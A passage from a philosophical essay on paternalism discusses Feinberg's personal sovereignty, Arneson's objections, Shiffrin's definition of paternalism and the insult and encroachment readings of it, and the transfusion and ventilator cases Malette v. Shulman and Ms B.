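Feinberg then extends the domain beyond the body to include some breathing space around it, which he compares to offshore fishing rights and which shrinks to almost nothing on a crowded street. He adds a person's land and belongings and her control over personal information. He thinks the most basic right is the right to decide how to live, and in particular to make the critical decisions about what to study, what work to do, whether and whom to marry, which church to join, if any, and whether to have children.

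Peter de Marneffe, in *Self-sovereignty and paternalism* (2013), describes a person's domain as her own mind and body, including even small matters such as what to daydream about and what position to sleep in. He says it has limits, and that nobody has the right to jump out of a window regardless of who is below. If a drug turned people into clever and elusive serial killers, nobody would have the right to take it, even though swallowing a pill is a very private act.

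Feinberg draws the border using Mill's distinction between decisions that chiefly affect the person who makes them and decisions that directly affect others. He tests it on a hard-working bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening and rises fresh for work the next day. The man's drinking has some effect on others. He could be improving his talents or spending more money, his habit saddens the colleagues who like him, and he sets a bad example to anyone who knows about it. Feinberg thinks these effects are too remote to take the drinking out of the man's domain. It would be preposterous for one nation to invade another because the other was neglecting its culture and making its neighbours sad.

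By this test, whether Angus smokes may well be his own business, at least if he does it alone. But it is not clear that Malcolm has crossed any border. The cigarettes belonged to the shops, and Malcolm did not need Angus's consent to buy them. If a country bought all the coal on the world market so that its neighbour would burn less, the neighbour might be furious, but its territory would not have been entered. Feinberg distinguishes a person's de facto freedom, the options open to her, from her authority to decide for herself. Malcolm has removed one of Angus's options for a week. A sovereignty theorist who thinks this wrongs Angus has to say which part of Angus's domain Malcolm entered, since he entered neither Angus's body nor his property.

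The case of the sister who wanted to invest in a friend's restaurant is easier. Her brother had her bank account frozen to stop her, but both the money and the decision were hers.

### Four ways of relating her right to her good

Feinberg thinks there are only four standard ways of relating a person's own good to her right to decide. To see how they differ, suppose that investing in the restaurant is worth 50 to the sister and keeping her savings is worth 80, but being overruled reduces her good by 10 through frustration and lost practice at making decisions. Her brother's intervention leaves her with 70, so she is 20 better off than if he had left her alone. He knows this, and we can ignore the lie he told the bank.

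Perhaps her right to decide derives entirely from her good, so she has it only insofar as it makes her life go better. Here it would make her life worse by 20, so she would have no right to be left alone and her brother would not have wronged her.

Someone who holds this view might reply that the right belongs to a general policy and shouldn't depend on one case. Suppose that when carers are mistaken, the option they impose is worth 20, or 10 after subtracting what the person loses by being overruled. If carers are right three times in ten, a policy of letting them intervene gives people 28 on average (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 10). They would get 50 if left alone, so they should have a firm right to be left alone. But the two policies are equal once carers are right two times in three, and when carers are right nineteen times in twenty, intervention gives people 67, so the right disappears as carers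 improve. Feinberg thinks Mill mostly held this view.

A bolder claim is that her right and her good always coincide, because overruling someone always does her more harm than it prevents. On this view, the harm of being overruled in this case must be more than 30, not 10. If the savings were worth 500 to her, it would have to be more than 450. It is hard to see why the misery of having her account frozen should always grow to exceed the harm that freezing it prevents.

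Feinberg himself holds that the right is basic and prevails over her good. The gain of 20 does not count at all in favour of overruling her. Her brother wrongs her by intervening and may not do so, even if her savings were worth 800 to her. Other people's interests, unlike her own, could justify interfering with her.

The remaining possibility is to balance her right against her good as separate considerations. We then need a weight for her authority over the decision, in addition to the 10 she loses in welfare. If the weight is 15, intervening scores 55 (80 − 10 − 15), which beats 50, so her brother may intervene. If the weight is 40, intervening scores only 30 and he may not. But even with a weight of 40, he may intervene if the imposed option is worth more than 100, and a large enough benefit will outweigh any finite weight. Feinberg objects that balancing restricts a person's authority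 even over matters that concern only herself, and so isn't really a view about sovereignty.

Only Feinberg's view gives the gain no weight. But balancing is also accuracy-insensitive, because the 15 or the 40 counts against the brother even if he is right about the restaurant. Being right can make his intervention permissible, but he has still overridden her authority and may owe her an apology. So we can believe that a carer who is right still wrongs the person he helps without agreeing with Feinberg that no benefit to her could justify the intervention.

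Feinberg defends the stronger claim by asking the reader to imagine being the person interfered with. You will welcome correction if you have made a simple mistake of fact, but you won't welcome having someone else's judgment imposed on you when the disagreement is about your values or the risks you are willing to take. You may even know that your choice is bad for you and make it anyway for the sake of a cause or another person. People who later regret a choice do not always wish someone had forced them to make a different one.

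This is persuasive when the carer and the person he helps want different things for her, but less so in the sister's case. She and her brother both want her to be financially secure, but she is wrong about whether the restaurant will survive. She has seen the accounts and has not welcomed the correction. Feinberg's division leaves out people who are mistaken about the facts and stay mistaken after seeing the evidence. It is not obvious that everyone who imagines being in that position would prefer to be left alone.

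In another of Feinberg's examples, a man lives under a brutal dictatorship, and people drag him by force into a free country next door. Perhaps he fights them from habit, out of loyalty to his family, or because he really prefers tyranny. He now has far more options, and Feinberg allows that his rescuers may be right that this is good for him in the long run, but still thinks they have violated the man's autonomy. Feinberg even says that a rational adult could have good reasons to give away everything he owns or, in the most extreme hypothetical case, to sell himself into slavery. Mill also thought of individuals as sovereign, but he was not willing to go that far.

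### The stranger in the bed

Spena (2010), in *Harmless Rapes?*, discusses a case from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein that supports the idea of a wrong without harm. While you are out, a stranger opens your front door with tools that don't damage the lock and takes a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets, a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, weighs too little to wear out the mattress, and leaves everything clean. He does you no harm in any ordinary sense, but he has no right to be there.

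In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein uses such cases to argue that liberals should give up Mill's principle that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. He would replace it with a "sovereignty principle", which allows only restrictions that secure people's independence from one another. He rejects the idea that the nap is wrong because it contributes a little to some larger harm, as when a factory releases a little poison into a river. A thousand such naps would do no more damage than the first.

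The stranger need not have a low opinion of you either. He might even admire your judgment. As an insult theorist could point out, he does show disrespect by ignoring your say over who sleeps in your bed. But this is disrespectful only because you already have that say, which you would not have if he slept in a hotel.

Spena thinks the harm principle can survive these cases if we understand harm less narrowly than Ripstein does, but he agrees that an act can be wrong independently of any bad experience it causes. Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, thinks sovereignty explains cases the harm principle cannot easily handle, but he argues that harm must also count separately. Otherwise the law could protect people from harm only when someone was interfering with their sovereignty, which is especially unattractive for people who lack the capacity to be sovereign, such as infants.

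Ripstein's stranger does no good, so he is not yet a carer. If he noticed a leaking pipe on his way out and mended it, saving your kitchen ceiling, you would be glad. You would still want to know what he was doing in your house, so the benefit does not seem to remove the trespass.

Whether this extends beyond property is a harder question. Spena takes a much graver case, involving the body, from John Gardner and Stephen Shute. A man rapes a woman who is unconscious from drink or drugs, and neither she nor anyone else ever finds out. Her life goes on exactly as before, but he has plainly wronged her. Gardner and Shute argue that the distress rape usually causes cannot be what makes it wrong. If it were, a victim's sense of violation would be irrational, because she would have nothing to feel violated by except that feeling itself.

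Decisions about how to live differ from both beds and bodies. People often interfere with a decision through someone's body or property, as when they lock her in a room or freeze her bank account, and Ripstein's example directly supports the complaint in those cases. It gives much less support when they interfere in some other way. We know whose bed it is before we ask whether the stranger should have been in it, but the dispute is partly about whether Angus's attempt to give up smoking belongs to him in the same sense.

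Gardner himself doubts the comparison with states. In *Ripstein on Private Authority*, he asks whether a person has the same relation to her limbs or her apartment as a state has to its territory, and finds the word "sovereignty" somewhat inflationary. He accepts that someone's word can settle what others may do with her body even when she is being foolish, for example when she has a giant squid tattooed across her whole face in her early twenties. But he thinks the wisdom of people's decisions may still help explain why they have this authority. A society might reasonably give owners wide control over their property, knowing that some will leave good houses empty, because that system leads to less waste and cruelty than any other. If that stops being true, he says, it is time to try a different system, other things being equal.

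This makes an owner's authority depend on how well the alternatives would work. If reliable carers could manage everyone's property better, the argument would favour handing it over to them. But Gardner also thinks it is sometimes more important for people to act freely than to act wisely. A sovereignty theorist needs this second claim, because it does not weaken as carers become wiser.

### Seat belts and fanaticism

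Arneson thinks it is fanatical to treat the right against paternalism as absolute. He argues that infringing even an important right can do its holder almost no harm. Your right to your property covers your spare shirt button, and a man who has fallen from a tall building has a right not to be shot as he passes an office window, even though he will be dead in two seconds anyway. Likewise, a seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice are both paternalistic, but the first barely affects people's control over their lives. The good that paternalism achieves may be enormous, and Arneson thinks we should infringe the right if that good is large enough and the intrusion slight enough.

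This is a strong objection to Feinberg's claim that the right always prevails, but it does not refute the right's existence. If the right should instead be weighed against other considerations, a seat belt law might slightly infringe drivers' rights and still be an excellent law.

Feinberg can't defend a seat belt law as a minor invasion with good effects, because he thinks sovereignty is all or nothing. A nation that respected its neighbour's sovereignty would not defend sending in a fishing boat by saying that the boat was small and the trip convenient. He advises liberals who no longer want to fight over seat belts to redraw the border of personal sovereignty so that it gives absolute protection only to critical life decisions. Wearing a seat belt would then fall outside that border, so a law requiring it would not invade anyone's sovereignty.

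That saves the all-or-nothing claim, but it means that a driver who resents the law would have no complaint based on her sovereignty, not even a small one. Many people who support such laws would still grant her a small complaint, and a balancing view can explain why. Redrawing the border also brings back the weighing that Feinberg wanted to avoid, because how critical a decision is seems to be a matter of degree. It also varies between people. A motorcycle helmet is a nuisance to most riders, but for a Sikh who wears a turban, wearing one can conflict with a religious duty, and British law has exempted turbaned Sikhs since 1976.

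Feinberg still includes the body in the domain of sovereignty, which creates a further difficulty because a seat belt is strapped across the body. If a person's sovereignty over the body is absolute, the seat belt law is an invasion after all. If it covers only important things done to the body, a stranger's brief unwanted caress might not count as an invasion, and Feinberg clearly thinks it does.

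Arneson also questions how Feinberg defends his position against apparent counterexamples. One is a law requiring walkers to wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Feinberg looks for non-paternalistic reasons to support it: some walkers won't have thought about the danger, the public may have to pay for their treatment, and a hunter who shoots someone by accident will suffer remorse. Arneson imagines a case in which none of these reasons applies. Everyone knows the risk, walkers who refuse to wear red have to buy insurance, and hunters feel no remorse. He still finds the law sensible, and concludes that the good it does the reckless walkers is enough to justify it. But one can agree with him about the law and still think that a walker who knowingly chose to wear brown has grounds for complaint.

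Feinberg applies his absolute ban on paternalism to the criminal law. He would let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, because he thinks criminal punishment and the condemnation that goes with it are a different kind of coercion. Arneson finds this puzzling. If harm to the smoker is a good reason for a tax, it is not clear why it should be no reason at all for a ban. The fishing boat example makes this worse for Feinberg, since it implies that even a small intrusion violates sovereignty, and a tax is presumably a small intrusion.

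### What the right costs

Arneson thinks Feinberg's view of human good makes an absolute right seem to require less sacrifice than it does. For Feinberg, what is good for someone depends ultimately on what she most wants for its own sake. If a man most wants to count the blades of grass outside courthouses, then counting them is what is good for him. Feinberg adds that nearly everyone needs certain things, such as health and a minimum of money, whatever else they want. But if a person's good is mainly the satisfaction of her desires, giving up some of it to protect a right may not seem very serious. It seems much more serious if some lives are better than others whatever the person wants, because respecting her choice may then mean letting her have a grim life when she could have had a good one.

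A desire-based view also limits what carers can be right about. The brother can know better than his sister whether a restaurant will fail, but if her good depends on her basic desires, he can do much less to correct her about what to aim at. On an objective view he could be right about that too, so respecting her choice would more often be worse for her. Arneson claims only that this removes one support for Feinberg's position, not that it refutes him. Feinberg could accept an objective view and say that the right prevails anyway, but he would then have to defend it in all the cases where respecting it leaves people worse off.

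Arneson adds that this loss falls unequally. People differ in how well they make decisions, largely because of their genes and upbringing. A perfectly good chooser loses almost nothing if the state gives up paternalistic laws, but poor choosers, who tend to have worse lives already, could miss out on large gains. Arneson concludes that opposition to paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers".

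Feinberg's account seemed attractive in Angus's case because it gives him as much authority over his life as anyone else, however weak his will. But it also means he is likely to lose more by having that authority than his stronger-willed neighbours do. He might think the loss worth accepting, since otherwise he would have less say over his life than they have over theirs. But if he stands to lose his health, it is harder to insist that he should have to accept the loss however great it is.

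Arneson's most basic objection to Feinberg is that a person's life does not belong to her in the way Feinberg supposes. He thinks she is more like a steward of land, who may use it as she sees fit within wide limits but may not let it go to ruin. In his view, everyone has a duty to make something worthwhile of her life, for herself or for others, and even Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, would be wrong to throw his life away for a frivolous reason. This is why Arneson thinks others may stop Tom, who wants to kill himself because someone else adopted the rabbit he wanted.

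If Arneson is right about stewardship, nobody has absolute authority over her own life. But he thinks a very wide range of lives satisfy the duty of stewardship, and that coercion might be justified only when someone is failing in it badly. A woman who loses her savings on a friend's restaurant is nowhere near failing that badly, so her brother could not use the duty to justify freezing her account.

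## The interrupted questioner and Shiffrin's account of taking over

In an example from a 2000 article by Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher has given a paper at a conference, and someone in the audience is asking a question that is important and central to the paper, but asking it badly. Another philosopher in the audience understands his point and fears that the speaker will never answer it unless somebody puts it properly. She interrupts and asks the question herself, much more clearly. As Fox notes, Shiffrin stipulates that the questioner is still entitled to the floor. He has not spoken for too long or broken any other convention of such discussions.

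Suppose the colleague who interrupts the questioner is right. Her wording is better, he would not have found it in another five minutes, and the speaker now gives exactly the answer he was hoping for. He can still complain that he hadn't finished, and it would be a poor reply to say that she finished for him and did it better. The complaint is small, and an apology would settle it. If the session had only a minute left, she may even have been justified in interrupting. But he does seem to have a complaint, and her being right does not seem to answer it.

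The colleague in this example acts out of concern for the question, not to benefit the questioner, so she is not a paternalist on the definition used so far. Fox agrees that she insults him but finds it odd to call this paternalism, and Begon reports that few philosophers share Shiffrin's view of such cases. Shiffrin uses a wider definition because she thinks that what people resent in paternalism can be present without benevolence.

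### Shiffrin's definition

Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, quotes her definition in full. In plainer words, one person, A, behaves paternalistically towards another, B, by doing something or failing to do it, if four conditions hold:

1. A aims to affect B or the area in which B is entitled to act for herself, or aims to avoid affecting them.
2. A's judgment or agency takes the place of B's.
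3. The behaviour is directed at B's own interests, or at other matters that are legitimately B's to control.
4. A does it on the grounds that A's judgment or agency in these matters is, or is likely to be, in some respect better than B's.

The colleague meets all four conditions. She means to affect the questioner's exchange with the speaker, she asks the question in his place, it is his turn to speak, and she interrupts because she thinks she can ask it better. Shiffrin's account also covers people like Malcolm, who doubts only his brother's willpower, because it includes agency as well as judgment.

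Shiffrin's definition of paternalism does not require force. Suppose a friend asks you to help him build shelves, and you refuse because you think it would do him good to learn carpentry and you don't trust him to learn it without a push. Shiffrin counts your refusal as paternalist, although you have not made him do anything. It would not be paternalist if you had refused because you didn't have time. She thinks even giving people more freedom can be paternalist. For example, someone may say she would rather not have an option, perhaps because she is afraid of giving in to temptation, and another person may provide it anyway because he believes the test will improve her character.

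The carer also doesn't have to be concerned for the other person's good. In another of Shiffrin's examples, a park ranger stops someone from attempting a difficult climb because the climber's spouse would be grief-stricken if the climber died. This ranger is thinking of the spouse, not of lichens like the ranger in Cornell's example. But the climber, or the couple, should decide whether to take that risk with their marriage, and the ranger has decided for them. As Begon explains, Shiffrin thinks we treat adults like children when we take control of any part of their lives that is legitimately theirs, whatever our purpose.

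Treating an actual child like a child is different from treating an adult that way. Groll imagines a ten-year-old, Fatima, whose father won't let her go to a very loud concert because he is worried about her hearing. Many people would call this justified paternalism. Shiffrin says it is not paternalism at all, and admits that some readers will find this terribly counterintuitive.

She also thinks that a carer can avoid paternalism by reasoning with the other person. The colleague might have whispered a better wording to the questioner and let him decide whether to use it. Begon reports George Tsai's argument that even offering reasons can be paternalist if it pre-empts reasoning the other person could have done himself. Whispering to the questioner at his first hesitation might well do that.

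### Disrespect for abilities and disrespect for control

According to Shiffrin, the motive behind a paternalist act shows a failure to respect the person's capacity to judge, her capacity to act, or the propriety of her control over what is legitimately her domain. Shiffrin joins these with "or", so any one of these failures is enough.

If the colleague fails to respect the questioner's capacity to judge or act, this presumably has something to do with what she thinks of him. She thinks he cannot put the question clearly, which is true, and she has heard enough of his attempt to be justified in thinking so. The justified-belief objection therefore applies to her just as it applied to Malcolm. Turner thinks the objection threatens any argument that tries to derive the wrong of paternalism from a negative judgment alone.

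Shiffrin may mean something else by respecting a capacity. Begon quotes her as saying that the paternalist disrespects the "core capacities or powers" that underwrite a person's autonomy, and we can respect those without thinking that the person uses them well. We respect a voter's capacity to judge by counting her vote, whether or not we admire her reasons. Similarly, the colleague could have respected the questioner's capacity to ask a question by letting him ask it, whatever she thought of his performance.

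This escapes the objection, but only by treating respect as leaving him room to use his abilities, and he is not entitled to that room everywhere. If he had started his question in the middle of the paper, the chair could have stopped him without disrespecting his abilities. We have to know whether it was his turn to speak before we can tell whether cutting him off was disrespectful, so the complaint about his abilities depends on the complaint about his control.

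The justified-belief objection does not apply to disrespect for his control. If the colleague thinks it is no longer his turn to speak, she is mistaken, even if she is right that his wording is muddled. If she knows it is his turn and interrupts anyway, she may have no faulty beliefs, and his complaint is about what she did.

She would have an answer if she were right that the questioner had forfeited his right to the floor, which Fox says happens when questioners are sufficiently unintelligible and interminable. So ability matters to the right only up to a point. The questioner has to be intelligible enough to go on, but he doesn't have to be as intelligible as whoever is sitting behind him.

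### Insult or encroachment

Shiffrin's account therefore has two readings. On the insult reading, paternalism is wrong because the carer acts from a low opinion of the other person. On the encroachment reading, it is wrong because the carer takes over something that is the other person's to control, which the carer can do without holding a false or unfair opinion of her.

Shiffrin's explicit statements support the insult reading. In a passage Cornell quotes, she writes that the motive is central to explaining why paternalism delivers "a special sort of insult" to competent people, and that paternalism disrespects important qualities of theirs even when it violates no separate right. Cornell considers his view close to hers, but he locates the insult in the act's meaning rather than its motive.

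The purpose of her article supports the same conclusion. She is defending a doctrine of contract law that lets courts refuse to enforce contracts whose terms are one-sided, exploitative or unfair. The doctrine seems to protect people from their own bad bargains. Shiffrin answers that a court may refuse because the state does not want to be involved in exploitation, without distrusting the exploited party's judgment. This defence works only if the reason for the refusal makes a moral difference. According to Begon, Peter de Marneffe objects that even when there is a good reason of this kind for a policy, it may still be paternalist if the state in fact adopted it out of distrust.

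On the other hand, Shiffrin's definition leaves out many insulting judgments. Suppose the colleague waits until the questioner has finished and the chair has called on her, then says she will try to explain what he was asking. Everybody in the room now knows what she thinks of his question, and he may find this more humiliating than an interruption. But she has taken nothing over, because he has finished and she is speaking in her own turn. If the insult were all that mattered, Shiffrin would not need to mention substitution or legitimate control. In another passage that Cornell quotes, Shiffrin also describes the paternalist as someone aiming "to take over or control" what is properly another person's.

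Groll, who is mainly discussing Gerald Dworkin's use of the phrase, takes substituting one's judgment for another person's to mean inserting it into that person's domain, where it does not belong. The phrase cannot mean replacing one judgment with another, as an ice hockey coach replaces one winger with another, because a carer often acts before the other person has made any judgment. Groll's reading explains why the phrase applies in only one direction. If the questioner had talked over his colleague and finished his question, nobody would say that he had substituted his judgment for hers.

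The insult reading is probably the better interpretation of Shiffrin, since she says outright that the motive explains the insult. But the insult is partly about the other person's control over her own affairs, and that part remains when the carer is right. The encroachment view is best understood as a modification of Shiffrin's account that still objects to taking over but no longer requires it to come from a low opinion of the other person.

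One of Fox's examples is awkward for anyone who does this. Suppose a friend of the questioner tells the colleague off and gives the questioner back the floor. Fox would not be surprised if the questioner felt even more patronised than before, although the friend has restored his control. Perhaps the friend has also taken over the decision whether to make a fuss. But it is at least as natural to say that the questioner feels humiliated at seeming to need a defender, which is a matter of insult.

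### A carer who makes no comparison

Suppose the colleague habitually finishes other people's sentences. She does it to her students, her husband and philosophers she thinks far cleverer than herself, and she rarely notices. She hears the questioner struggling, wants to spare him embarrassment, and asks the question for him in better words than he would have found. She has not asked herself which of them is the better judge of how to put it, and she did not speak because of any opinion about that.

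This is paternalist on the definition used elsewhere, since the colleague acts for his sake and without his consent, but not on Shiffrin's, because she does not act on the grounds that her judgment or agency is better than his.

A modest carer can still meet Shiffrin's definition, unlike one who makes no comparison. Mills (2013), in *The Problem of Paternal Motives*, points out that a person can judge someone else's abilities negatively while thinking himself equally prone to that failing. But Shiffrin's definition requires only that the carer think his judgment or agency better in some respect. Even if Malcolm smokes too, he may think that this week he can be trusted to keep cigarettes away from Angus and that Angus can't.

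A defender of Shiffrin might say that the sentence-finisher must think her wording better, or she would not have offered it. But she can prefer her wording without comparing her judgment with the questioner's, and people often act from habit without any view about whether they do it better than others. Anyone who doubts that a person could interrupt without making that comparison can imagine a machine that rewords muddled questions and has no beliefs about itself.

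The questioner may be less hurt when he learns that his colleague interrupts everyone, but she still stopped him from finishing his question. An encroachment theorist can say that she wronged him slightly. The insult account leaves little to object to, since her only unflattering belief about him, that he was struggling, is true. On Cornell's version, the interruption might be insulting because of how it looked to the rest of the room, but that would depend on whether they knew about her habit.

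If we drop the comparison, taking over what is someone else's includes grabbing the microphone to show off, and even stealing a television. The encroachment view then no longer identifies a wrong found only in paternalism, and Shiffrin wanted to explain something special about it. This loss seems acceptable when the question is whether a carer who is right still wrongs anyone, since the fact that theft involves the same kind of wrong hardly excuses the carer.

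### Quong's fifty pounds

Jonathan Quong thinks that Shiffrin's emphasis on legitimate control leads her to misclassify obvious cases. He returns to the lender who refuses to lend a friend fifty pounds for fear that the friend will spend it on heroin. The lender controls what happens to the money, so Quong concludes that Shiffrin cannot call the refusal paternalist, although it plainly is.

Begon replies that Quong is looking at the wrong domain. The money is the lender's, but he is trying to influence what his friend does to his own body, which is the friend's to control. Shiffrin's text supports this reply. Groll quotes her as saying that A can act within her own rights and still be paternalist if A is moved purely by disrespect for B's agency in matters that are B's and aims to manoeuvre around that agency.

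This rescues the definition, but it is less clear what would be wrong with the refusal on the encroachment view. The friend has the same options he would have had if the lender had been broke, and he has lost no control over the lender's money because he never had any. The refusal may be aimed at his domain, but it does not enter it. The insult reading explains more easily why the refusal seems paternalist, because a lender who distrusts his friend differs from one who has no money to spare mainly in his reason for refusing. But if the friend really would spend the money on heroin, the insult reading faces the justified-belief objection again.

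Groll discusses a similar case in which the person helped is an adult. This Fatima also loves loud concerts, and her doctors have told her she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. She has ignored their warning. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, and Rob knows she will take it with or without his permission, so he hides his keys. He is entitled to keep his car at home, but Groll thinks he wrongs her. Groll holds that competent people have a right that nobody else act solely or overridingly for their good without their authorisation. Rob infringes this right because he hides the keys for the sake of Fatima's hearing.

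In *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, Sheintul (2022) objects that this right would make ordinary presents suspect. Sam has told his co-worker Amy that he enjoys reading, and she buys him a book for his birthday simply to make him happy. Groll would say that Amy reasonably believes she has Sam's implicit authorisation. Sheintul doubts that merely working together gives her any. If Amy had infringed a right of Sam's, even permissibly, she would owe him something like an apology, and she obviously doesn't.

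In Sheintul's second version, Sam has said that he dislikes reading for pleasure and does not want a book. Amy gives him one anyway because she thinks he is missing out. This time she does wrong him, but Sheintul thinks this is because she ignores his wishes about something that was his to decide. The right at stake, if there is one, is against others taking over matters within one's legitimate sphere. Sheintul follows Tsai in counting interfering, intruding, circumventing, supplanting and replacing as ways of taking over, and adds ignoring.

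This is the encroachment view stated as a right. Sheintul thinks Rob infringes that right because choices about Fatima's hearing are hers to make. But Fatima would miss the same concert if Rob had hidden his keys to save petrol, and then she would have no complaint. It is hard to see how the same act interferes with her choices in only one of these cases. And if ignoring what someone wants is enough to count as taking over, then anyone who ignores a friend's request to borrow fifty pounds takes over the friend's affairs, whatever the reason.

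An encroachment theorist could answer that the motive matters, as Shiffrin says it does, because it shows whose decision the carer has made, not because it contains a low opinion of anyone. When Rob hides the keys to save petrol, he decides what to do with his petrol, which is his business. When he hides them to protect Fatima's ears, he decides whether a concert is worth the damage to her hearing, and enforces his decision. That decision belongs to Fatima, and Rob has made it for her even if he is right that the concert isn't worth it.

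None of this obliges anyone to pay for heroin. The lender can refuse because he wants no part in it, which is a decision about his own conduct, like the court's refusal to enforce an exploitative contract. But he may not know whether he is refusing for that reason or to keep his friend off heroin, and it would be strange if the friend's whole complaint depended on the answer. Someone who finds this too strange can say that the lender takes over nothing and does no wrong. The encroachment view would then apply to the frozen bank account and the interrupted question but not to refusals to help. That means giving up Shiffrin's example of the shelves, which many people would do without much regret.

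### What makes a matter someone's own

Begon rejects Quong's objection but thinks it reveals a real difficulty. Shiffrin's definition depends on which matters are legitimately under a person's control, and she does not say how to determine which these are. Groll quotes her acknowledging that a full account of paternalism will depend on "a fleshed-out account of autonomy rights".

The gap is easy to overlook in the questioner's case because the conventions of the conference fill it. They give him the turn to speak, and he would have had no complaint in a seminar where people interrupt one another freely. No such convention settles whether Angus's attempt to give up smoking is his alone, or how much say a climber's spouse should have in a dangerous climb.

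Fox gives an example in which the definition's verdict depends on how we fill the gap. Social workers take children into care from a struggling household. Fox thinks this is paternalist towards the parents on Shiffrin's definition, even though it is done for the children, because raising children is ordinarily for parents to control. But Fox also says that sufficiently bad parents forfeit the right to make decisions for their children. If these parents have forfeited it, the social workers have not taken over anything that was still legitimately theirs. We cannot apply the definition until we know whether they have, and that is probably what the parents and the social workers are arguing about.

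An encroachment theorist could adopt Feinberg's account of the personal domain, though its boundaries are disputed. Sheintul, following Begon's doctoral thesis, suggests the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities as another starting point. Health, education, play, intimate relationships, religion and politics all contribute to a flourishing life, so decisions about them plausibly fall within a person's own domain.

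If health is part of a flourishing life, then Fatima's hearing matters, but it doesn't follow that she should decide what happens to it, especially if Rob would decide better. A carer who is right could argue that she would flourish more with less control, and the encroachment view would then have the same trouble with accurate carers that Mill had. But Nussbaum's list is of capabilities, which are things people should be able to do if they choose, so a defender could say that it protects choosing as well as health. In that case, though, the importance of choosing justifies Fatima's control, and the list only specifies which choices are important.

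Sheintul's definition of a person's sphere does not supply the missing justification. Under this definition, a person has legitimate control over a matter insofar as he has a claim right against others taking it over. But the right Sheintul proposes is a right against others taking over matters under that person's legitimate control. Because the definition and the right each depend on the other, they give someone who doubts that Angus's smoking is his own business no reason to accept that it is.

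Groll suggests that such a right might protect some important interest or, as a Kantian would argue, might rest on the capacity of mature adults to set their own ends. A carer who would serve the protected interest better could challenge the first kind of right, unless the interest is in deciding for oneself, but could not challenge the second in this way, because Fatima can set her own ends however badly she looks after her ears. But Groll admits that both proposals need far more work, and a Kantian still has to explain why being able to set ends gives a person authority over some matters and not others.

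## The blood transfusion given against a written refusal

Few people doubt that a woman's body is hers to control, so medical cases mostly avoid the question of which matters are a person's own. On 30 June 1979, an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, aged 57, to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. Her husband had been driving when their car hit a truck head-on. The crash killed him and left her unconscious and bleeding heavily. Her doctor gave her a blood transfusion despite her written refusal, which led to the Ontario Court of Appeal's decision in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990).

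David Shulman, a family doctor on duty in the emergency department, started Mrs Malette on intravenous fluids. A nurse then found a card in her purse, printed in French, which Mrs Malette had signed but not dated. On it she declared that she was a Jehovah's Witness, wanted no blood under any circumstances, and fully realised what this implied. She did not object to substitutes such as saline. Shulman learned of the card promptly, but when Mrs Malette's blood pressure fell sharply, he gave her blood himself and accepted full responsibility. About three hours later her daughter arrived, told him that her mother would not want blood, and signed a document forbidding it, but he continued the transfusion.

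Shulman thought the blood was necessary to save Mrs Malette, and that saving her was his professional duty. He also had doubts about the card, because she might have left the faith, signed it under pressure from her family, or not understood the risks. She might also have changed her mind if she had been awake and a doctor had told her she was about to die.

She recovered well and sued. The trial judge dismissed her claims against the hospital, its director and four nurses, but held that Shulman had committed battery and awarded her $20,000. He also found that Shulman had been careful, competent and well-motivated, and might well have saved her life. The appeal judges upheld the finding of battery and the award.

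### What battery requires

Justice Robins, writing for the court, defined battery as intentionally touching someone without her consent in a way that is harmful or offensive to a reasonable sense of dignity. A doctor can therefore commit battery without negligence, injury or ill will, and even while improving the patient's health. Robins accepted that Shulman's belief in the need for blood was honest and even justifiable, but held that this was no defence.

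Shulman's lawyer argued that a doctor who had behaved so well, with such a good result, should pay only nominal damages. Robins thought the argument had some merit, but he upheld the $20,000 award because the trial judge had found that Mrs Malette suffered mentally and emotionally. The transfusion would have been a battery even without this distress, which affected how much she received.

The claimant in *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (England and Wales High Court, 2002) did not ask for compensation for distress. Ms B, a 43-year-old who had trained and managed social workers, had been paralysed from the neck down since a haemorrhage in her spinal cord in February 2001. She could not breathe without a ventilator, and she asked the hospital to switch it off. In April two psychiatrists judged her competent to make this decision but then changed their reports, so the hospital called off its preparations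 to switch off the ventilator. On 8 August another psychiatrist found her competent, and the hospital accepted his assessment but kept ventilating her.

Ms B's doctors could not bring themselves to turn off her ventilator. They offered to reduce its breaths over about three weeks and not increase them again if she could not cope. She had less than a 1 per cent chance of breathing unaided, so she would almost certainly have died slowly, and she refused. In January 2002 she went to court. Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss held that Ms B had been competent since 8 August and that the hospital trust had been treating her unlawfully ever since.

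Ms B had asked for nominal damages to mark the trespass. Butler-Sloss decided on a small award but left the amount open, and The Independent's *Miss B*, a news report on the judgment, gives it as £100. The small sum does not mean that the English hospital did the lesser wrong, since more than seven months of unwanted ventilation is hardly a smaller intrusion than an afternoon and evening of unwanted blood. Mrs Malette received money for what she had suffered, whereas Ms B wanted a court to say that the trust had no right to do what it did.

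Nobody had treated Ms B with contempt. Butler-Sloss thought that the staff deserved the highest praise for their care, and that the two anaesthetists who gave evidence liked and respected Ms B. Both anaesthetists considered her competent to decide about her treatment. One felt she was being asked to kill Ms B.

A court's finding of battery does not prove that the doctor did a moral wrong. Judges may want a simple rule because they cannot easily tell good medical judgment from bad. A follower of Mill could defend the law of battery on that ground alone, but would then have no objection to a doctor known never to be mistaken. Neither Robins nor Butler-Sloss argued this way. Robins held that people must be free to make choices that fit their own values, however foolish those choices look to others. Butler-Sloss said that the case was not about Ms B's best interests, and that a competent patient's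 best interests are irrelevant once she has the relevant information and refuses.

### Emergencies and incapacity

If Mrs Malette had carried no card, Shulman could lawfully have given her blood. Robins relied on a standard textbook account of when a doctor may treat without consent in an emergency:

1. The patient is unconscious or cannot decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for her is available.
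2. Waiting for consent would put her at risk of death or serious injury.
3. A reasonable person would consent, and this patient probably would too.

The card meant that the third condition was not met. A doctor may presume that an unconscious stranger would consent to treatment that could save her life, but not after reading that she refuses that particular treatment. Robins added that real evidence against the card would have changed the result. If the nurse had also found a recent letter in which Mrs Malette renounced her faith, Shulman could have treated her like any other emergency patient. But he had no such evidence, and he could have raised the same doubts about almost any card.

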